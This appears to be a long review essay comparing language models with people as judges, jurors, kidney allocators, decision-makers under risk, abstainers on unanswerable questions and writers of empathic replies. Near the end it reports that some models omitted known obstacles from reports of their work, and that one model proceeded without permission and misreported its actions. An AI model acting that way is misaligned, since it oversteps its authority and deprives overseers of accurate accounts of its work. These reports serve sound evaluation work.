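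That second argument doesn't work, because judges can be better than students overall and still be worse at setting aside a defendant's charm. Similarly, experienced drivers are better than learners but may well check their mirrors less.

The first argument is right about judging in general, but it is hard to apply to this experiment. The legal question was the same for both defendants, so if following the precedent would have led to a bad result, a wise judge should have departed from it for both. None of the judges mentioned their sympathy, so nobody could challenge it. Their behaviour is uncomfortably similar to that of Batson's volunteers, who favoured people they empathised with while agreeing that this was less fair. If the judges' motive was mercy, a lighter sentence would seem a better way to show it than a different answer to a question of law.

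The judges have one fairly good defence. The precedent was weak, so they may have thought the law allowed either result and let the defendant's character settle a close case. But if the law is evenly balanced, tossing a coin would be fairer than favouring whoever makes the better impression.

Posner used the same image in his lecture, saying of cases that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ...". His argument concerns who should answer for a decision that reasoning cannot settle, not whether people judge more accurately. Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its ruling, but the same was apparently true of the 31 judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who wants rulings to rest on reasons that could justify them, would have to fault those judges too. A model has one advantage here, because anyone who suspects it of favouritism can give it the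 same case with a different defendant. His other objection is that human judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to social and political pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce artificially.

Norton describes following the rule as strictly as GPT-4o did, while using judgement in how to announce the result and how to keep the parties from needing one. If the law compels a result that will set a bad precedent, Norton will "hold my nose and do it", and perhaps add a footnote regretting the outcome or urge the higher court to reconsider. Norton also warns lawyers in advance that they might dislike the ruling and would do better to settle. This approach fits neither side of the experiment. Recording only "affirm" or "overturn" doesn't capture how a judge announces a result or encourages the parties to settle.

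### Models as jurors

Jurors have no legal training and mostly decide what happened and whom to believe, so following precedent can't help a model much in that role. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment, led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, judged sexual assault cases. The models' judgments varied less than those of human jurors, and the models needed more convincing before they would convict. But like human jurors, they judged white defendants more harshly and believed more strongly in guilt when the complainant had reported the assault sooner.

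ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were also cautious about convicting at a mock trial held by UNC School of Law in October 2025, where they unanimously acquitted a fictional 17-year-old of robbery. In the real case on which the trial was based, a judge convicted the boy and an appeal court upheld the conviction. The law professor who designed the mock trial had defended him. One case can't show whether the judge or the models were right.

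The evidence on consistency is mixed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, and their sentences varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. But Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, found that awards varied widely in a job-discrimination case. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards to the employees ranged from $20 million to $325 million across runs. The models may be more consistent when there is a familiar range to stay within, as there often is in sentencing.

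Liu tested five models released between April and August 2025 for several biases, usually running each version ten times, and compared them with published results from people. People rate someone's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale after learning that someone else has harmed that person. The models' ratings of a student whose classmate broke her iPad rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points. This looks like excessive sympathy, and the student had done nothing to earn the higher rating. Prestige mostly affected the models' answers less than it affects people's. For example, whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State made much less difference to the models' answers. The tests were small, and some models refused to answer some questions.

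The largest study of this kind, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026), had 20 models play jurors in 500 criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. The models ranged from GPT-4o Mini, released in July 2024, to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of the 20, GPT-5.4, also wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each simulated juror had a personal history and a political leaning from very conservative to very liberal. The jurors decided each case with and without a statement in which the defendant pleaded for sympathy, expressed remorse or justified their actions.

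To measure the effect of a statement, Wu placed every possible verdict on a scale of severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15 and calculated

effect = severity without the statement − severity with it.

A positive number means the statement helped the defendant. The average was positive for only five of the 20 models. The averages ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3, both small shifts on a 15-point scale. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts didn't change. With Claude Opus 4.6, a statement led to a lighter verdict 8% of the time and a heavier one 14%.

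Kahhale and colleagues' human jurors, by contrast, recommended much shorter sentences after reading about the defendant's remorse. Kahhale's jurors were sentencing a man already found guilty, while Wu's were deciding whether the defendant was guilty and of what, so the two results don't directly conflict. An emotional appeal may seem like an attempt to distract a juror from the evidence. Wu cites research in which such appeals backfired with human jurors too, and a recent experiment in which 66% to 75% of people kept their first opinion of a case.

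The defendant's identity mattered more than what they said. The simulated jurors were generally lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own and harsh towards those with opposite backgrounds. The jurors' politics also strongly affected their severity. So the indifference to the defendant that models showed in the war-crimes appeal seems to depend on the role they are given. A model playing a judge applies the law, but one told that it is a 28-year-old law-firm assistant who went to Black Lives Matter protests produces the partiality it associates with such a person. This output imitation of bias may be useful to a lawyer rehearsing a speech, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do without an assigned persona. No people decided Wu's cases, so the resemblance to human jurors rests on earlier research that used other cases.

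### Choosing between two patients

The legal experiments provided a precedent or some evidence to follow, but the choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) have no official answer. Two patients need the only available kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many children depended on them. The researchers took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of people, *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), and presented the whole series to each model 60 times.

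Where only age or only drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They varied far less than people did:

| Who chose | Model released | Choices that went against the respondents' own majority |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3.6% |
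| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.2% |

The figure for GPT-4o may be too high, since the paper's question-by-question results imply about 0.1%.

The 17.3% in the table measures how often different people disagreed, while each model's figure measures how often the same model gave different answers across runs. Sixty runs of GPT-4o are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people. The table therefore doesn't show that individual people were less certain than the models. People can disagree even when each of them is certain, as when one would always choose the parent and another would always choose the teenager.

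Dickerson and colleagues answer that a hospital using such a system would probably put every case to the same model, so they are comparing that model's answers with the range of human opinion, not treating the model as a population. Relying on one model for every case is a good reason to worry. Suppose 60% of doctors would choose the first of two patients for a kidney. Patients like the second would still get the kidney 40% of the time if different doctors decided such cases, but might never get it if one model decided them all. The problem comes from giving every case to one decision-maker, so a single very decisive doctor with the same power would cause it too.

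A group of different models is a closer match for a group of people, and the models did disagree. In one pair of 32-year-old patients, the first had one child and took one drink a day, and the second had two children and took two drinks a day. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (a 2024 model that the table omits) nearly always chose the first. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and both DeepSeek models usually or always chose the second.

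The models' preferences were also less settled than their repeated answers suggest, because some changed with the order of the patients or the pairs. When the researchers described the second patient before the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash switched in 43% when the pairs came in a different order. Nearly all these switches were in pairs that differed in the number of children. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, didn't switch in any pair.

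### Weighing one thing against another

A second experiment used eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers compared the models with 289 people who had judged all 28 possible pairs. People generally put age before drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

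Choosing like this resembles take-the-best, a rule that chooses between two options using the first clue that separates them. The rule is much less attractive when each clue is a separate moral claim, because a slight advantage on the first claim would outweigh an enormous one on the second. But the models' priorities were not very stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers and age first when they couldn't.

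Dickerson and colleagues also used harder cases that had divided people in earlier research. When one patient was better in every respect, over 90% of people typically agreed, and the models agreed with them. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose differently from most people. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list. Often, nothing outweighed a patient's criminal record in the models' choices, whereas people would sometimes overlook it for someone with children.

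DeVita predicted something like this, arguing that people learn what they owe to others by living among them. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. The models and the majority of people disagree about how much each consideration should count, and people also disagree about this among themselves. Someone who thinks organs should go where they add the most years would say the models chose better than the majority.

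### Tossing a coin

McElfresh and colleagues let some people toss a coin instead of choosing a patient, and Dickerson and colleagues later gave the models the same option. Tossing a coin is a respectable default under uncertainty in such a case because it gives both patients an equal chance and spares whoever decides from ranking two lives.

People tossed the coin in every kind of pair. We can estimate how often from a later part of the study, in which the researchers tested how well models predicted people's choices. Before extra training, Qwen3-14B, released in April 2025, never tossed the coin. It predicted 58.0% of choices correctly when people had to pick a patient, and 45.2% when they could also toss. If it predicted people's choice of patient equally well both times, people picked a patient in 45.2/58.0, or about 78%, of cases and tossed the coin in the other 22%. The same calculation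 with three other models puts coin tosses at between 19% and 26% of cases.

The models hardly ever chose to toss a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people. To check whether the wording was the cause, the researchers replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these either. Asking for more information would have been sensible, since three facts are not enough to allocate a real kidney.

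Raising a model's *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely to appear, is an easy way to make its answers more random. At a high temperature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 tossed the coin almost every time but also produced a lot of gibberish. At the normal setting, some models tossed the coin a little more often when they could not see their earlier answers. Under that condition, Gemini 1.5 Pro always tossed it for two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking. This is closer to real indecision because it depends on who the patients are, but oddly it occurred in pairs where most people have a clear preference.

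These results describe models released in 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the kidney choices or the war-crimes appeal on models from late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Training models on people's choices

The researchers then fine-tuned four fairly small models on human decisions: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B (from July 2024), and two sizes of Gemma 3. The data came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. The models trained on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and the researchers tested them on the last ten. Qwen3-14B improved the most, from 58.0% to 76.7% accuracy when people had to choose a patient, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when they could toss a coin.

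This is a small trial of the idea, which DeVita attributes to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, that enough of the right training could produce the decisions people make. It went fairly well. Models that had chosen heavier drinkers too often now favoured lighter drinkers about as often as people did.

After the training, all four models also began to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not toss in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models learned to express indecision without learning when it is appropriate.

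However, the test was harder than it looks, because the model was given descriptions of the two patients but no information about who was choosing. Suppose a quarter of people would toss a coin over a certain pair. Even a model that estimated this share exactly would get many individual answers wrong, because it couldn't identify which people belonged to that quarter. If people tossed in 22% of cases and a model tossed at random, about 78% of its tosses would be in cases where the person had chosen a patient. The models may therefore have learned a little about which pairs are difficult. To find out how much, researchers would need to have many people judge the same pairs, then compare how often people and the model tossed the coin for each one.

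Showing larger models 20 of one person's decisions did not help them much to predict that person's other 20. When people had to choose a patient, GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 60.5% to 57.2%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%, so the decisions did contain useful information.

A hospital that wanted to predict when people would hesitate might not need a language model. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, predicted the 132 people's choices about as well as the best fine-tuned model. Its accuracy was 64.4% when people had the option of tossing a coin. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that any system used for such decisions show several defensible choices and how often people make each one. The system could then warn a committee that a case is contested without having to reproduce people's hesitation.

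## Tests of how language models handle uncertainty

The kidney choices had no official answer, so nobody could say when a model should have hesitated. Researchers have also given language models many tests of uncertainty from economics and psychology that involve only money or facts. These test two abilities: choosing sensibly when the outcome is uncertain, as an investor has to, and knowing when one doesn't know. People can have either ability without the other. A good poker player, for example, may still be confident about directions that are wrong.

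### Known and unknown odds

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave models a simplified version of Ellsberg's bet. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and another holds 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model chooses an urn to draw from, and a red ball wins the same prize from either. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, showing much stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically do. The figures for people come from earlier studies, and the models were mostly small ones that anyone can download, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. One Olmo model largely followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem to have no preference.

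Always choosing the known urn sounds like extreme caution, but it could be a very slight preference that the models apply every time. If red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, the two bets are worth the same, so a model that would give up one cent to avoid the unknown urn would score the same as one that would give up $10. To tell them apart, researchers could make the known urn gradually worse, with 24 red balls, then 23 and so on, and record when each model switches to the unknown urn.

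Tak and colleagues also offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always chose whichever option paid more on average. Without written reasoning, many models' choices barely changed with the payoffs. Models that reasoned first also did better on basic tests of consistency, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

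The researchers then tried to induce sadness in the models, because earlier experiments had found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. They either prompted the model to imagine being a sad person or steered it towards sadness. Prompting made Qwen3-4B slightly more averse to the unknown urn, the opposite of the human result. Steering made Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo 3 less averse, as in people, but Qwen3-8B's results were erratic.

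The models' written reasoning suggests why the two methods differ. A model prompted to show an emotion reasons about that emotion. For instance, it may write that the user wants it to act afraid, then work out what a frightened person would choose. Steering instead gives the reasoning itself an emotional tone. The methods also had different effects in the gambles, where Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when a prompt told it to be afraid. When the researchers steered it towards fear, it gambled less than it did without steering but still responded to the payoffs.

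The sadness result is weak evidence that prompting produces output imitation while steering produces something closer to functional replication. If a model chooses the known urn nearly every time, anything that makes its choices more random will lower that rate and look like reduced ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues found that steering did make choices somewhat less consistent. Disturbing the model's activity equally strongly in a direction unrelated to sadness would help show whether this explains the result.

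### Playing against people

Most of these comparisons use human results from other experiments. For *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), however, Li, Zhang and colleagues recruited 360 people and gave them the same instructions as five models released in 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

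In a reworded Iowa Gambling Task with new payoffs, all five models beat the 120 people who played it. Four came close to the scores of standard algorithms for this kind of problem and learned to prefer the good decks faster than people did. Towards the end, people drew about equally from the two good decks, while each model favoured one, and which one varied between models.

To compare how people and models learned, Li and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each choice from the results so far. The fitted values suggest that the models relied more on the accumulated record than people did, chose the deck with the best record more consistently and, except for GPT-4o, reacted more strongly to penalties. Memory may explain part of the difference. A model normally has the earlier rounds in its prompt, while a person has to remember them, and patients who can't because of hippocampal damage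 do badly at this game.

In the second task, players knew the odds. One of ten boxes, some red and some blue, contained a coin, and players bet a share of their points on the colour of that box. The models almost always chose the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was six to four. But people adjusted their bets to the odds much more than the models did. They bet about 25% of their points at six to four and considerably more as the odds improved, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. Those two models had the highest scores. Gemini, which usually bet less than 30%, did worse than people.

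Betting heavily on any favourable odds earns the most points on average, so it is the right strategy for this score. It would be a terrible way to handle savings. Suppose someone starts with £1,000, repeatedly bets 90% of what they have at six to four, and wins six bets out of ten, as the odds predict. Each win multiplies their money by 1.9 and each loss by 0.1, which leaves

£1,000 × 1.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ £4.70.

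Someone who bet 25% each time would have about £1,207. The heavy bettor averages more, over £5,000, but only because a few very lucky runs pay enormous sums. A person who bets cautiously at six to four may be worse at maximising points but better prepared for decisions that risk their own money.

In a third task, players sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning, and most of the models again did better than people. So the models' more consistent choices did not make them slow to adapt, at least when they kept getting feedback.

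### Which human biases models share

People often take different risks depending on whether the same result is described as a gain or a loss. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example with two questions. In the first, people imagine receiving $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most take the $500. In the second, they imagine receiving $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most gamble. But both questions offer the same choice, between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

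Bini and colleagues asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, including some about overconfidence. Newer and larger models gave more answers that matched the typical human bias on the preference questions. Claude 2 gave one such answer out of six, Claude 3 Haiku three and the larger Claude 3 Opus four. But newer and larger models made fewer mistakes on the belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two out of ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

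They found the same improvement in forecasting. A model saw 40 past values of a quantity that followed the rule

x(t) = μ + ρ·x(t − 1) + random shock,

and then forecast the next two. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of one value carries over into the next. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, expecting a run of high values to last too long. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the larger ones came close to the true ρ.

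Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate, but they did not test either idea. Newer models don't always have human-like preferences. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-4B, a small model released after all twelve of these models, showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

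Asking a model to play a particular person doesn't reliably reproduce that person's attitude to risk either. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), Song, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of people who had taken surveys in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Each model then made the lottery choices those people had faced. Both models were more cautious than the real respondents, and their answers for Hong Kong and Nanjing were further from the respondents' when the prompt was in Chinese than in English. The prompt's instruction to weigh expected income carefully against potential risks may have contributed to the caution. In Li and colleagues' betting task, GPT-4o was also more averse to risk than people were, but three of the other four models were less averse, so language models don't seem to share a single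 attitude to risk.

### A game of infinite average value

A low bid for a gamble could come from a settled way of weighing risk, or from having read that people make low bids. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tried to tell these apart using the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle that is about three centuries old. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the player wins $2; on the second, $4; on the third, $8; and so on, doubling each time. The chance of first getting heads on toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so the average payout is

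½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The average payout has no limit, so someone who cared only about that average would pay any price to play. But people offer little, which is sensible because seven games in eight pay $8 or less.

Huang and colleagues asked 28 models, released between December 2024 and April 2026, to name the most they would pay. They ran each model 10 times at temperature 0, where its answers vary least, and 30 times at 0.7, and took the median bid. Twenty-six models gave a finite bid at temperature 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at temperature 0, with a median of $20. On this evidence alone, the models look as cautious as people.

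The researchers then changed the game in four ways. They chose changes for which earlier research on people suggests how bids should move:

| Change | Response that counted as human-like | What the 28 models did |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 20 tosses | A bid below the average payout, now $21 | 25 or 26 bid the average payout |
| 100 games, with $10,000 to spend | More than for one game, but less than $100 per game | 13 to 15 bid $100 per game, the most they could afford |
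| The player has $100 or $10,000 | A somewhat higher bid when richer | 5 did this; 13 bid nearly everything they had; 10 showed little or no consistent change |
| The player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | A bid that rises with pay | 4 to 6 did this; nearly all the others showed no steady rise |

Where the table gives a range, the number depended on the temperature.

The most revealing change is the first, which limits the game to 20 tosses. The average payout is then $21, because each toss contributes $1 and the last dollar evidently comes from the prize for 20 tails in a row. The limited game can never pay more than the original and occasionally pays much less, so nobody should offer more for it. But at temperature 0.7, half the models that made finite bids offered $10 or less for the original, and all but two of the 28 models bid the average payout for the limited version. At least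 11 models must therefore have offered about twice as much or more for the worse game. The models seem to calculate the average when it is finite and otherwise choose a number that sounds reasonable.

Bidding $100 per game in the second version is no better. In 100 games, about 50 will pay $2, 25 will pay $4, 12 or 13 will pay $8, and so on. Each prize level adds about $100 to the total, until the prizes become too rare to expect in 100 games. A typical run pays roughly $1,000, so a player who spent $10,000 on it would usually lose most of the money. Huang and colleagues call these bids "computationally rational", which fairly describes the arithmetic but not the decision to bid that much.

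The third change tests the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's 18th-century explanation of people's low bids, which is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. On this view, a richer player can afford to bid somewhat more. Thirteen models did bid more when the player was richer, but they bid nearly the player's whole fortune for a single game that pays $2 half the time. In the fourth version, the prompt gave the player's job as sorting farm produce, nursing or managing computer systems, and most models' bids did not rise steadily with the job's pay.

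Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt helped a little. Across 28 models and four changes, the number of sets of answers at temperature 0 that counted as human-like rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, while the pattern stayed the same in 73. In three Qwen3 models, the fine-tuning that makes them assistants lowered just over half of the bids but usually left the pattern of responses unchanged. Both methods changed the size of the bids more than how the bids varied with the game.

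Huang and colleagues tested no people, so they compared the models with an ideal human pattern that many real players might not follow. They also turned off written reasoning for most of the models and allowed only a number as the answer. A person who had to answer instantly might also bid inconsistently. Even so, a buyer who pays more for less doesn't value risk consistently, whatever people would have done. In most of these models, the original low bid was output imitation.

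### Why guessing pays

The second ability, knowing when one doesn't know, is easier to score because many questions have checkable answers. Models often fail at it by *hallucinating*, which means stating something false but plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

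"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some of the false statements that models make to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives a rough idea of how many others never appear. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear just once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

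A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, it scores *p* points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above 0. Of ten widely used tests that the paper examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong, and the tenth might give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

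Suppose that two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The guessing model scores 70 and the abstaining model 60, so the guessing model appears better, although it has made 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with a size that depends on how confident the model should be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is then worth, on average,

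*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model scores best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point when *t* = 0.5, 3 points when *t* = 0.75 and 9 points when *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. In the example above, with a penalty of 3 points, the honest model would still score 60 and the guesser would score 70 − 90 = −20.

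The instructions would state the confidence threshold for answering, which matters because the right threshold varies, from very low for a pub quiz to very high for a drug dose. Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues point out that people mostly learn the value of admitting doubt outside exams, where a confident mistake can be embarrassing or worse.

The mathematics shows what the grading rewards, but it does not show that the grading caused any particular model to guess. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers and, in some cases, specifically to reduce hallucination. But some evidence suggests that later training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after learning to predict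 text and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false assumption, concern events after the model's training, call for a personal opinion, or have no known answer. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

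Results varied widely. Some models scored almost perfectly on a set of questions with unknown answers but hardly ever abstained on a set of medical questions. The larger versions of Llama 3.1 were barely better at abstaining than the smallest. When models did abstain, they were usually right to, so their main fault was answering when they should have abstained. Another language model classified which replies counted as abstaining, and its classifications matched those of human judges 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

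Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length were worse at abstaining than the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. The researchers had made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented what was missing. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly but abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and sometimes less often.

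Tülu 3 is a family of models whose developers published each stage of training, which makes it easier to examine the cause. The early stages of fine-tuning mostly made the model better at abstaining, though not when a question lacked necessary details. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention. One would expect this reduction from Kalai and colleagues' argument, since such training rewards a model for the right answer but not for pointing out that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

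There were no human participants, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Most people would probably ask about the dog's weight. They might do much worse on a mathematics problem with a missing condition, especially in an exam, where students tend to assume every question has an answer.

### Representing doubt, reporting it and acting on it

A model that answers a question it should have declined may have no internal sign that anything is wrong. Alternatively, it may have such a sign but leave it out of the answer, or express doubt and then continue as if it had not. These faults need different remedies, and the evidence suggests that the lack of an internal sign is often not the main problem.

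GPT-4's calibration before reinforcement learning suggests that models can register uncertainty that their answers don't express. The reasoning that models write before they answer also suggests this. When Kirichenko and colleagues scored this reasoning as well as the final answers, they found many more expressions of doubt, even where the final answer had none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. However, some of the written doubt is uninformative. The developers of s1.1 trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length, and counting its reasoning led to more false alarms on questions that had answers.

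Instructions can also help. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when a model should not answer, models abstained more often on unanswerable questions without refusing many more of the ordinary ones. The prompt could hardly have had this effect if the models had no way of telling the two kinds of question apart. The researchers still doubt that such a prompt solves the underlying problem, and their examples of invented details suggest that models sometimes fail to detect that information is missing.

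A language model can fail to report facts that are not in doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, which found both models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On most alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Omitting a known obstacle is a clearer failure of reporting than giving a wrong birthday, because the model already has the information it leaves out.

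Acting on uncertainty is a separate weakness. Many models offered nearly their whole fortune to play the St. Petersburg game once, even though the prompt gave them all the information they needed about it. In the betting task, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about the same when the odds changed from 6:4 to 9:1, though the change was visible to them. That was a reasonable way to earn points, and the task doesn't show whether either model would bet less with someone's savings. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved in September 2026, had problems with both acting and reporting. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and misreported what it had done.

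Models sometimes fail to detect uncertainty, but the larger gap therefore seems to lie in reporting it and acting on it. Models can often detect when they lack the information they need, at least on the kinds of question researchers have tested, which contradicts part of the strong claim about machines. But the person asking about her dog sees only the final answer, so if the model's uncertainty appears only in its reasoning, she could still give the wrong dose.

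## Experiments comparing empathic replies from people and machines

A message of sympathy can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers comparing people's empathy with a machine's rely on human raters. Someone describes a problem, a person and a language model each write a reply, and the raters score the replies. The rater may be the person with the problem, someone imagining being that person, or an outsider.

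The researchers also decide whether to hide each reply's author from raters, name the author truthfully, or lie, for example by presenting a model's reply as a person's. Lying lets them separate two influences on the scores. The *text effect* is how much higher raters score the model's words than the person's when they believe the same thing about the author. The *label effect* is how much higher raters score the same words when they believe a person, rather than a model, wrote them.

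### Doctors on Reddit

In the best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers. They put each question to ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after its release. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without being told who wrote them, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of the 585 judgements. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

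One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave a number for Poison Control. The chatbot's reply began with sympathy and long instructions for rinsing the eye, and mentioned only in the last paragraph that blindness was unlikely. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply, though a frightened reader might have preferred to see the reassurance first.

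The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. Length explains part of the result, since the evaluators' preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0% when the doctor's reply was in the longest quarter of doctors' replies. A bigger problem is that doctors may write quite differently to their own patients than they do when answering strangers on Reddit unpaid. The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper, none of them was the patient, and they did not score accuracy separately.

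They may also have guessed who wrote each reply, although the researchers had removed obvious clues. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study, compared advice about medicines from doctors and ChatGPT. The doctors outperformed ChatGPT, and three evaluators recognised the chatbot's replies at least 98.6% of the time.

Most later comparisons have also favoured the machine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies. Thirteen found the chatbot more empathic, and two, both about skin conditions, favoured people. Across the 13 studies that could be pooled, chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow bell curves, a chatbot's reply would outscore a professional's about 73% of the time.

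Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. The other study used an established ten-question scale for consultations, and ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a range of 10 to 50. In another of the studies, ChatGPT's full-length replies scored significantly higher than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief replies did not.

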